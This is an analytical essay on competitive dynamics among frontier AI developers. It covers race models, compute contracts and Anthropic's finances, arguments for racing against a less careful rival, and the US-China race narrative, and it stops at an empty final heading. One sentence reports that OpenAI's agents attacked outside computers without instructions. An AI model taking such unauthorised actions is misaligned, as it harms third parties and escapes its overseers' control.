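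*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. Gan attributes the difference to two causes: the labs compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger it adds. Averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, competition for leadership accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

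Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition at the level that makes labs choose that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if the scenario were right. It is not evidence that real labs race because of one another. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger alone would lead a lab to refuse such a delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so competitive pressure must be large to account for the difference.

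In the model, a lab that halves the share of its compute going to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, arrives only four months later, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Stretching the period to 69 months, the pace these labs would jointly choose, means cutting that share to well under 1 percent, which is close to a halt in capability research. If only one lab adopts that pace, the others slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments by one firm, which in their model lead rivals to slow down too. Gan warns that the response depends on how the prize works. In Gan's model, an agreement that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, like the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race.

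Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. Both can be right because the models give firms different ways to respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can see its rival speed up and react, and the longer it takes to notice, the larger the lead a cheating rival can build. Openness helps if firms have an agreement to protect or expect to keep reacting to one another. Otherwise, they may only learn how close the race is.

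Papers also reach opposite conclusions about the effect of danger itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe makes the region larger. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard favours pacing. The results differ because extra danger gives a follower no reason to wait if it faces the same catastrophe either way, whereas a leader that can lower the risk by pausing gains some safety. This is the same issue as the added risk in the two-firm example, and it suggests that a frontier developer well ahead of its rivals has a better selfish case for slowing down than one of several evenly matched competitors.

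Competition can even cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. In the second case, a rival's early deployment gives a firm a reason to wait, which is the opposite of step 4.

There is a little evidence on how players behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made more unsafe choices, and the opponent's behaviour and the first round also mattered. That fits the weaker reading of step 4 better than the stronger one, since players with a dominant strategy would have no reason to react to their position or their opponent. But the race was short, the analysis was exploratory, and each player's risk was private,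 so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour when a catastrophe would be shared.

### Racing without the incentives of a race

A payoff table describes which actions would benefit a firm, but Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race hard without having the incentives of a race. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event's incentives are not those of a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

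Grace's distinction matters because people use the idea of a race to justify imposing serious burdens on others and giving up on coordination, on the assumption that their rivals can't be influenced. It also limits what can be inferred from developers' behaviour. Two firms that believe the risks are 15 and 25 percent will race. If the true figures are 25 and 40 percent, each would do better to hold back whatever the other did, but their behaviour would look the same as if their beliefs were correct. A better estimate of the danger would help those firms more than a treaty. The speed of AI development is therefore weak evidence for step 4, since firms may move fast because they are trapped in a race or because they misjudge the risks.

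The wooden horse comparison works less well when the danger is shared. If one developer's AI system could harm everyone, a developer that holds back is not safe either, which is Dziuda's reason for joining in. That reason is good only if one more developer joining adds little to the danger. The comparison also treats each developer as a single decision-maker. Some people inside a company may collect their salaries and shares long before anyone finds out whether the system is dangerous, so going fast can be in their interest even when it isn't in the company's.

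### Does the winner take most?

Whether firms race depends as much on the size of the prize as on the risk. With risks of 15 and 25 percent, the two-firm example is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize is above 26.7. Between 17.6 and 26.7 it is a game of chicken, and below 17.6 neither firm races. If rivals can quickly copy the winner's work, the prize shrinks, which removes much of the pressure to race. In Gan's limiting case, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead and they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on.

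The main argument for expecting a large and lasting prize is that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the idea with a factory that could make every ping-pong ball the world wants. If someone built a second factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory. Training a model is like building the factory, and answering a question is like making a ball. Network effects could add to a single firm's advantage, since more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

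Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, identify significant economies of scale and warn that the market could tip towards one or a few firms. Yet the market they observed in November 2024 was more competitive than in September 2023, when they circulated their first draft and OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By the revision, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers, and the top-ranked model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-placed lab's best model. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals despite losing most of its technical lead, which is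 a difficulty for premise 2 because that premise ties the advantage to capability.

Goldstein and Salib think that fast followers will keep the market competitive, because being first with a new level of capability is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. "Cheap" may be too strong. If methods improve about sixfold a year, the outside estimate given in the previous section, a follower needs about 40 percent of the leader's compute after six months and a sixth after a year. The other savings have to come from imitation or from accepting a slightly weaker model. Accepting a weaker model saves a good deal because the last increment of capability costs the most. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data, a source of network effects, matters less than it did because progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning in virtual environments that engineers build.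 They seem right about data, though a large customer base still helps to pay for the engineers.

A market without a monopoly can still push firms to expand. Suppose a new model costs $8 billion and earns an extra $2 billion a month until rivals match it. If they take six months, the developer makes $4 billion and has a reason to start on the next model at once. If they take three months, it loses $2 billion and might do better by copying rivals instead. Copying at roughly the speed that Goldstein and Salib describe can therefore keep developers racing for a series of temporary profits rather than a single lasting advantage, though very fast copying can stop the race. The four leading labs behaved much like this in 2024. Korinek and Vipra report that all of them had released or updated their top model within about three months, and that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after a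 rival took first place.

The largest prize in the race games is a permanent lead. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the main uncertainty is how long this takes. In the second, AGI differs from those technologies in ways that could make the lead permanent. The record up to December 2026 fits the first view better, with three companies at the front and Chinese developers some months behind. It doesn't rule out the second, which concerns systems more capable than any now on sale. Developers can act on the possibility of a permanent lead without having seen one, and Anthropic's warning to investors that it will lose unless it "closes the loop" suggests that at least one developer takes that possibility seriously.

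## Investment, debt and organisational pressure inside AI companies

A developer may want to expand because it fears a rival will gain a permanent lead. Premise 3 of the developer argument is the stronger claim that falling behind would ruin the developer. Whether that is true depends largely on what the developer has already promised to pay.

### From compute contracts to growth

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to order compute long before it knows how much its customers will spend. The supplier buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and wants a contract that makes the developer pay for them even if it doesn't use them. The developer signs for an amount it can afford only if its revenue keeps growing. That growth depends on building models that customers prefer to its rivals', which takes more compute, so the developer signs another contract.

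Anthropic's filings for its share offering show this cycle in unusual detail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company had purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion by November 10, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Outsiders calculated the earlier figure of roughly $800 billion from the October filing, which left the total blank.

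Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it owes. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, about 1 percent of what it now owes. The company told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

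Suppliers do some of the borrowing behind the contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a new warning in the November filing that some suppliers depend on outside loans, and that if lenders pull back, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centres. His company SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and would benefit if other suppliers failed, but *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (Milwaukee Sun) also reports worries among investors that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for data-centre developers.

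Some suppliers also finance the developer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Much of this money would return to the suppliers as orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended such deals at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025, arguing that a supplier can pay upfront and the developer can repay it as revenue grows. But he added that a company that signs enough of these deals may need to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 (Sources, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*).

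Anthropic's share offering closed on November 20. The company announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The previous record for a stock-market listing was the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in June.

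These figures can be used to estimate how long Anthropic could last without growing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September 2026. If sales stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than next year's compute payments alone. Its other costs, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations, are about $23 billion a year. To cover the gap, it has about $249 billion, made up of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October and the proceeds of the offering. If compute payments after the first year are a constant $117 billion a year, which matches the total due by 2030, the money lasts until late 2030 with flat revenue. If revenue instead falls by 40 percent a year, the money runs out in 2029. Anthropic therefore has to grow to honour its contracts,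 but it has roughly three or four years to do so or to get out of them. A developer with the same obligations and less cash would have much less time.

### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the best-known defence of heavy spending on an earnings call in July 2024. He told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could put any spare infrastructure to other uses.

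This is an ordering problem, like that of a newsagent who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 and earns 4 if a customer wants it, but nothing otherwise. Another unit is worth ordering if the chance that someone will use it is above one quarter. The developer should keep ordering until

$$P(\text{demand} \le \text{order}) = \frac{4-1}{4} = 0.75$$

which is the 75th percentile of demand. A developer that follows this rule expects to buy too much three times in four. It is still right to do so, because each missing unit costs it 3 in lost profit and each spare unit costs only 1. Idle chips are therefore weak evidence that a company was reckless.

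A developer can also buy too much without losing money. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 units, the best order is 75, and the developer makes a loss only if demand is below 18.75, because the revenue from each unit sold covers the cost of four. But a loss may bankrupt the company. The last column of the table assumes that any loss does, and that bankruptcy destroys a future business worth 560, about five years of expected profit at the best order.

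| Units ordered | Chance of buying too much | Chance of a loss | Expected profit | Expected profit minus expected cost of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 6.25% | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 40% | 10% | 88 | 32 |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 100 | 30 |
| 75 | 75% | 18.75% | 112.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 100 | −40 |

The risk of bankruptcy cuts the best order from 75 to 40. So Pichai's claim can be right for a company that could absorb the loss but wrong for one that couldn't. Alphabet has a second advantage if its other businesses can use the units its AI customers don't. If those businesses get a value of 0.5 from each spare unit, the best order rises to the 86th percentile.

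The claim also depends on the assumption that a unit earns 4. If competition cuts that to 2, the best order drops to 50 even for a company with no fear of bankruptcy. Prices are most likely to fall when many developers have over-ordered at once and are trying to fill their data centres, so a company that plans on today's prices will underestimate the cost of a glut.

### Buying ahead of revenue at Anthropic

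Amodei describes his own decisions in similar terms, saying that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it buys too little compute and risks bankruptcy if it buys too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him as wanting to buy an amount that the company could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" of its forecasts. In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is 10 units, which earn 40, so this rule allows an order of 40, which is also the best order in the table's last column. With 35 in the bank, the company could order 75 and still obey the rule. Raising money therefore leads even a cautious developer to expand, because it makes larger orders safe.

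In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy far more compute, given that he expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Anthropic had begun the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no "hedge on earth" could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the cost of the compute.

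He also rejected the idea that Anthropic had to match a competitor that bought $1 trillion of compute when it could afford only $300 billion. The extra compute would bring some gain, but with diminishing returns, and the competitor might go bankrupt first. His position is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of step 4 and fits better with a race in which a firm tries to stay close to its rivals without taking their worst risks.

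Amodei said that Anthropic's compute purchases would not cover another full year of tenfold growth. Revenue then grew even faster, reaching an annual rate of $67.8 billion by the middle of the third quarter, compared with about $42 billion on a tenfold path. Anthropic had to rent $5.0 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, at well above its long-term contract prices. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, although the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations more than accounts for the loss.

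Even if short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, Anthropic overpaid by $2.5 billion in a quarter when it earned $17.0 billion. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that a developer short of compute may also have to limit usage or delay new customers, which could cost more than the higher prices. Still, overinvesting was the greater risk for Anthropic this year. The company survived ordering too little compute and then raised a record sum, but by Amodei's reckoning it would not have survived ordering too much on the scale Patel suggested.

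Anthropic could make up the shortage only because another company had chips to rent. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.0 billion, about a third of its revenue, from a single customer, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. If every developer ordered as carefully as Anthropic, the market would have less spare capacity and ordering too little would do more harm.

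The simple ordering example leaves out research. In Amodei's account, a company decides how much compute to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training. In his hypothetical example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to earn $150 billion from customers and trains models on the other half. If demand is a third lower than expected, the company only breaks even, but it has about two thirds of its compute for research. If demand is higher than expected, profits rise but less compute is left for research. Spare compute is therefore useful to any developer, and ambitious researchers inside the company may not see over-ordering as a mistake.

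### Whether investors demand growth

Investors sometimes punish companies for expanding. On October 28, Alphabet reported capital spending of $51.4 billion in one quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure. At that rate it would spend more than $200 billion in a year. Goldman Sachs had projected a little over $300 billion for eight technology companies combined in 2025. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, reports that Alphabet spent $9 billion more cash than it generated and that its shares fell by as much as 13 percent, erasing $500 billion of market value. Its revenue had grown by 25 percent and its cloud revenue had doubled, but revenue still missed forecasts, so spending was not the only reason for the fall. Even so, the fall is some evidence against the claim that shareholders leave companies no choice but to spend more.

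Subhani expects the companies to keep spending anyway and calls this "a game of chicken nobody can quit". In the formal game of chicken, a firm does best by quitting if its rival is committed to continuing. If Alphabet keeps spending despite its shareholders' objections, either its managers think the race has different payoffs or they have a drive to expand that investors don't share.

Three weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the expected range. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors would not pay that for a company they expected to stay the same size. If Anthropic announced that it had stopped growing, its shares would probably fall sharply, and staff who hold shares would lose much of their wealth.

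Outside shareholders have little power to make Anthropic grow. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Outside investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they can't vote in managers who promise to expand faster. Their pressure gives Anthropic an incentive to grow, but it doesn't force the company to grow unless Anthropic needs their money again to pay for its contracts.

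### If the revenue doesn't arrive

The consultancy Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would fall $800 billion short of the revenue needed to fund their capital spending in 2030. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on Georgetown University's website, raises this to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that AI chips wear out or become obsolete in one to three years. Companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years. The assumed lifespan greatly affects reported profit. On $60 billion of chips, a company that assumes a six-year life records a cost of $10 billion a year, but if the chips last two years, the true cost is $30 billion a year.

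The paper argues that these accounts give large companies a temporary "capital subsidy". These companies can charge low prices while appearing profitable, and by the time the chips need replacing, customers have built the models into their own systems and find it hard to leave. Short chip lives would also make it harder for a developer to stop investing, because it would lose its capacity within a few years if it didn't replace its chips. However, replacing worn-out chips only maintains capacity and does not count as growth.

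The paper's estimate of chip life is the weakest part of its argument. It relies partly on physical failure rates from an anonymous Google engineer, and partly on the fact that answering a question on an older chip costs about five times as much as on the newest one. But older chips become worthless only when buyers can get enough new ones, and they can still bring in revenue while developers pay a premium for whatever they can rent at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026. The paper also treats a continued rise in capability as increasingly implausible, an assumption that the progress of 2026 has made outdated. Its warning about customers being locked in fits poorly with Anthropic's worry that its customers can leave whenever they like.

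The paper is more persuasive about what a crash would leave behind. After the telecommunications bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply and use it to compete. Chips that lose most of their value in a few years offer newcomers much less. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, also expects a crash to favour the strongest companies. He compares it to the railway busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

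If Wheeler is right, a crash would ruin some developers and benefit others, so the two groups should order differently. A company as rich as Alphabet has less to fear from over-ordering, because a crash that makes its data centres unprofitable may also let it buy competitors cheaply. An independent developer has more reason to be careful, since surviving the crash would be worth more to it and, if it failed, a larger rival would take its business. Premise 3 therefore describes independent developers better than it does the companies that spend the most.

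### Pressure on staff who object

Commercial pressure can also change who wins arguments inside a company. Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety, but *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. The admission is candid, since he had a reason to deny it, but it doesn't show which decisions changed.

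Business researcher Victor Frimpong tries to describe the process more systematically in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026). He uses "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company's formal ethical oversight has little effect on its decisions. He compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes such as the departure of AI ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI. He finds similar problems across the companies. Reviewers lose authority or have no effective way to raise concerns with someone who can stop a release, deadlines leave them too little time, and responsibility is scattered across departments.

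All of this is plausible, but the design can't show that competition is the cause. All four companies Frimpong chose face intense competition, so he can't compare them with one that faces less. An ambitious founder or ordinary bureaucracy could weaken reviewers in the same way. Public documents also overrepresent visible failures, because a reviewer who quietly persuades a team to delay a product rarely makes the news. Frimpong presents the method as a way to explore how organisations work, not to test cause and effect. A stronger study would follow decisions inside one company and check whether reviewers lost more arguments in the weeks after a rival's release.

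### Commitments the companies chose

A critic can fairly object that these companies chose to sign their contracts, so the pressure to grow is self-imposed. The critic can also argue that money already spent on data centres and the last model is a sunk cost, so it doesn't justify building another model that won't earn back its further costs.

Money already spent is a sunk cost, but a payment due in 2029 is not. The developer still has to make it unless it can cancel, resell the capacity, renegotiate or default. Anthropic's November 2 filing listed $895.4 billion in obligations, of which $213.8 billion was in arrangements that someone could terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Anthropic controls only some of those termination rights and conditions. Either side can end its agreements with SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month when fully delivered,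 on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027. Resale works badly when a developer most needs it. If the price of compute halves, a developer that owes $100 billion for capacity recovers only $50 billion by subletting it and still has to find the rest.

The contracts are binding, but developers keep choosing to sign them. Anthropic's reported total rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days after that filing. Amodei describes a range of orders that the company could survive, and says he spends somewhat less than some of his competitors. A developer usually signs in response to an incentive, but the contract may then leave it with little choice for years.

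Even then, the contracts require revenue, not better models. A developer could meet them by finding more customers for its existing models or by running those models more cheaply. But customers are free to switch, which ties revenue to capability. Amodei told Patel that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose demand, and Patel guessed that its profits would last two months. Neither gave evidence for how fast the decline would be, and premise 3 depends on that speed.

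Amodei also expects the pressure to ease. In his simplified example, a model that cost $1 billion to train earns $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. The company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. He thinks training costs will eventually level off, if only because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. Developers would still have to replace their models, but they could do so without growing.

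Until that happens, a developer that wants to be able to slow down has to sign contracts it can cancel, and pay more for the compute. Anthropic bought its expensive short-term compute to meet a surge in demand, but those contracts would also be the easiest to drop if it decided to train less.

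## The argument that someone worse will build it

Many people who run AI companies think that even a developer that could cancel all its contracts shouldn't slow down, because a less careful developer would then take the lead. This is a moral argument for expanding, so it could apply even to a company with no shareholders. Governments use a national version, in which a democratic country has to stay ahead of a hostile one. Both versions depend on four premises.

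1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Whoever leads will have a large say in how it turns out.
3. We are safer than whoever would lead in our place.
4. Our taking part doesn't speed everyone up too much.

Premise 1 can be true of each developer without being true of all of them together. If there are three leading companies, each can truthfully say that the other two would carry on without it, but progress would slow a great deal if all three stopped. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable, arguing that technology follows money and that regulation can change what makes money. Premise 3 can't be true of everyone who believes it. If each of the three companies thinks it is the safest, at least two are mistaken.

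### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's founders thought a company building AI carefully could reduce the risk from the whole industry as well as from its own models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good researchers, so rivals have to match them to compete for staff. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society supervise everyone. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

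Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks a company's example has some effect even if the company isn't in the lead. But the effect is stronger if it is, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Under premise 4, that acceleration is a drawback of the strategy, so its defenders have to show that the benefit is larger.

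His evidence is mostly anecdotal. A rival that hears from a few lost recruits may change its recruitment pitch without changing how it trains models. Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees is a firmer example, since the White House accord signed that month advocated similar steps across the industry. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without instructions that summer, so every company had a reason to accept more supervision whatever Anthropic did.

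Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Neither point shows whether the strategy reduces risk, but Karpf's is a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of premise 3.

### A displacement test

A careful developer removes some risk by taking the place of a worse one, and adds some by leaving everyone less time to prepare. Its entry reduces the total risk if

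$$q(R_w - R_c) + (1-q)s > mh$$

where q is the chance that it takes the lead from the worse developer, and R_w and R_c are the risks of catastrophe when the worse and the careful developer lead. If the worse developer keeps the lead, the careful one's example still reduces the risk by s. Entry brings powerful AI forward by m months, and each lost month adds h to the risk.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent if the worse developer leads and 12 percent if the careful one does, and that the careful developer has an even chance of leading if it enters. If it enters but doesn't lead, its example still lowers the risk by one percentage point. Its entry also brings powerful AI forward by six months, and each of those months adds half a point of risk. Entering therefore removes 4.5 points of risk and adds 3, for a net reduction of 1.5 points. The other rows of the table change only the figures listed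 in them.

| Assumption | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| The careful developer has only a 25% chance of taking the lead | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| The worse developer's risk is 14%, not 20% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Each lost month adds 1.4 points | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Each lost month adds 1.4 points, but entry costs only two months | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The figure of 1.4 points is the average effect of a month's delay in Gan's model of three labs, which is based on a scenario, not measurements. Outsiders can observe who leads and roughly by how much, but the other quantities in the test are guesses. Nobody has measured the risk from any developer, and nobody can observe how much slower the field would have moved over the past six years without Anthropic. Amodei believes that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy, but that record can't show what would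 have happened without the company.

The argument is stronger for staying in the race than for entering it. A company that has already drawn rivals into faster competition can't undo that by closing, and its departure might slow them only slightly while removing whatever good influence it had. But each later decision to expand needs its own justification, because the reasons for staying at the frontier may not justify pushing it forward.

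The worse developer in the test must also be the one that would otherwise have led. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, a new American company mostly displaces another American company. Suppose its work reduces the chance of a Chinese lead from 5 percent to 4 percent. Even if a Chinese lead would raise the risk by 50 percentage points, the company would reduce it by only half a point this way. The argument about China therefore works better for a whole country than for a company justifying its own growth.

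### The national version

In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's official web page gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain broad economic and security benefits. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

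Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sets out the reasoning behind this position before criticising it. According to this reasoning, the two countries are in a decisive race to AGI, the winner gets a permanent advantage, and the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips and technology. "Safer" in premise 3 then has a different meaning than it does for Anthropic, because the main danger is that a hostile government will hold the power, whether or not its AI works as intended. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.".

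*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that the military should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. Hegseth might be right about some military systems, but he assumes the answer to the displacement test, and his statement includes no estimate of either risk.

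Leaders of AI companies make the national argument too. *Against racing to AGI* notes that both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, link democratic countries developing AGI first to a more democratic world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. This question is about premise 2, and the Action Plan's promise that the winner will set standards doesn't answer it.

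There is little direct evidence for premise 3 either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI strategy. Players tended to portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as more irresponsible than either. These portrayals are evidence of what the players expected rather than of how governments behave. The games also showed a danger that the displacement test leaves out. A losing state often started a conflict to stop its adversary's values from becoming permanent, even when the leading side had made its AI safe.

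### Is China racing?

The national argument requires only that a Chinese developer would take the lead if American ones stopped, whether or not China is racing now. That is plausible, since Chinese models are some months behind. This is a reason not to fall behind, but to justify going as fast as possible, a government also needs to believe that China would quickly catch up if the United States slowed down.

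In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see no clear sign that China is trying to be the first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, although they cite a 2025 NBC report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, describes Chinese national programmes to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government. It puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet spent nearly that much in one quarter of 2026.

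Low spending might reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cautions that the Chinese government's deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. An all-out Chinese race looks unlikely so far, but the available evidence can't rule out an undisclosed decision to start one.

Researchers were worried about the language of racing before the current models existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They said that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of a race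 with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Some of those actors profit from the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. OpenAI has used it to argue against rules on training with copyrighted material, which have little to do with who builds AGI safely. A self-interested argument may still be correct, but companies use this one against so many different rules that lawmakers should ask how each rule would affect the lead.

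Arbel and Tokson think that belief in a race can help to create one. Each country takes the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, which seems to confirm the original fear. The damage depends on which game the countries are playing. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other, talk of an inevitable race can destroy the trust that keeps both from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race whatever they believed about each other. Careful language would help most where the countries could also reach an agreement.

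Governments have made a small start on cooperation. Amodei welcomes the incident-reporting hotline that the White House set up with China in September 2026. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with President Xi.

### How knowledge leaks

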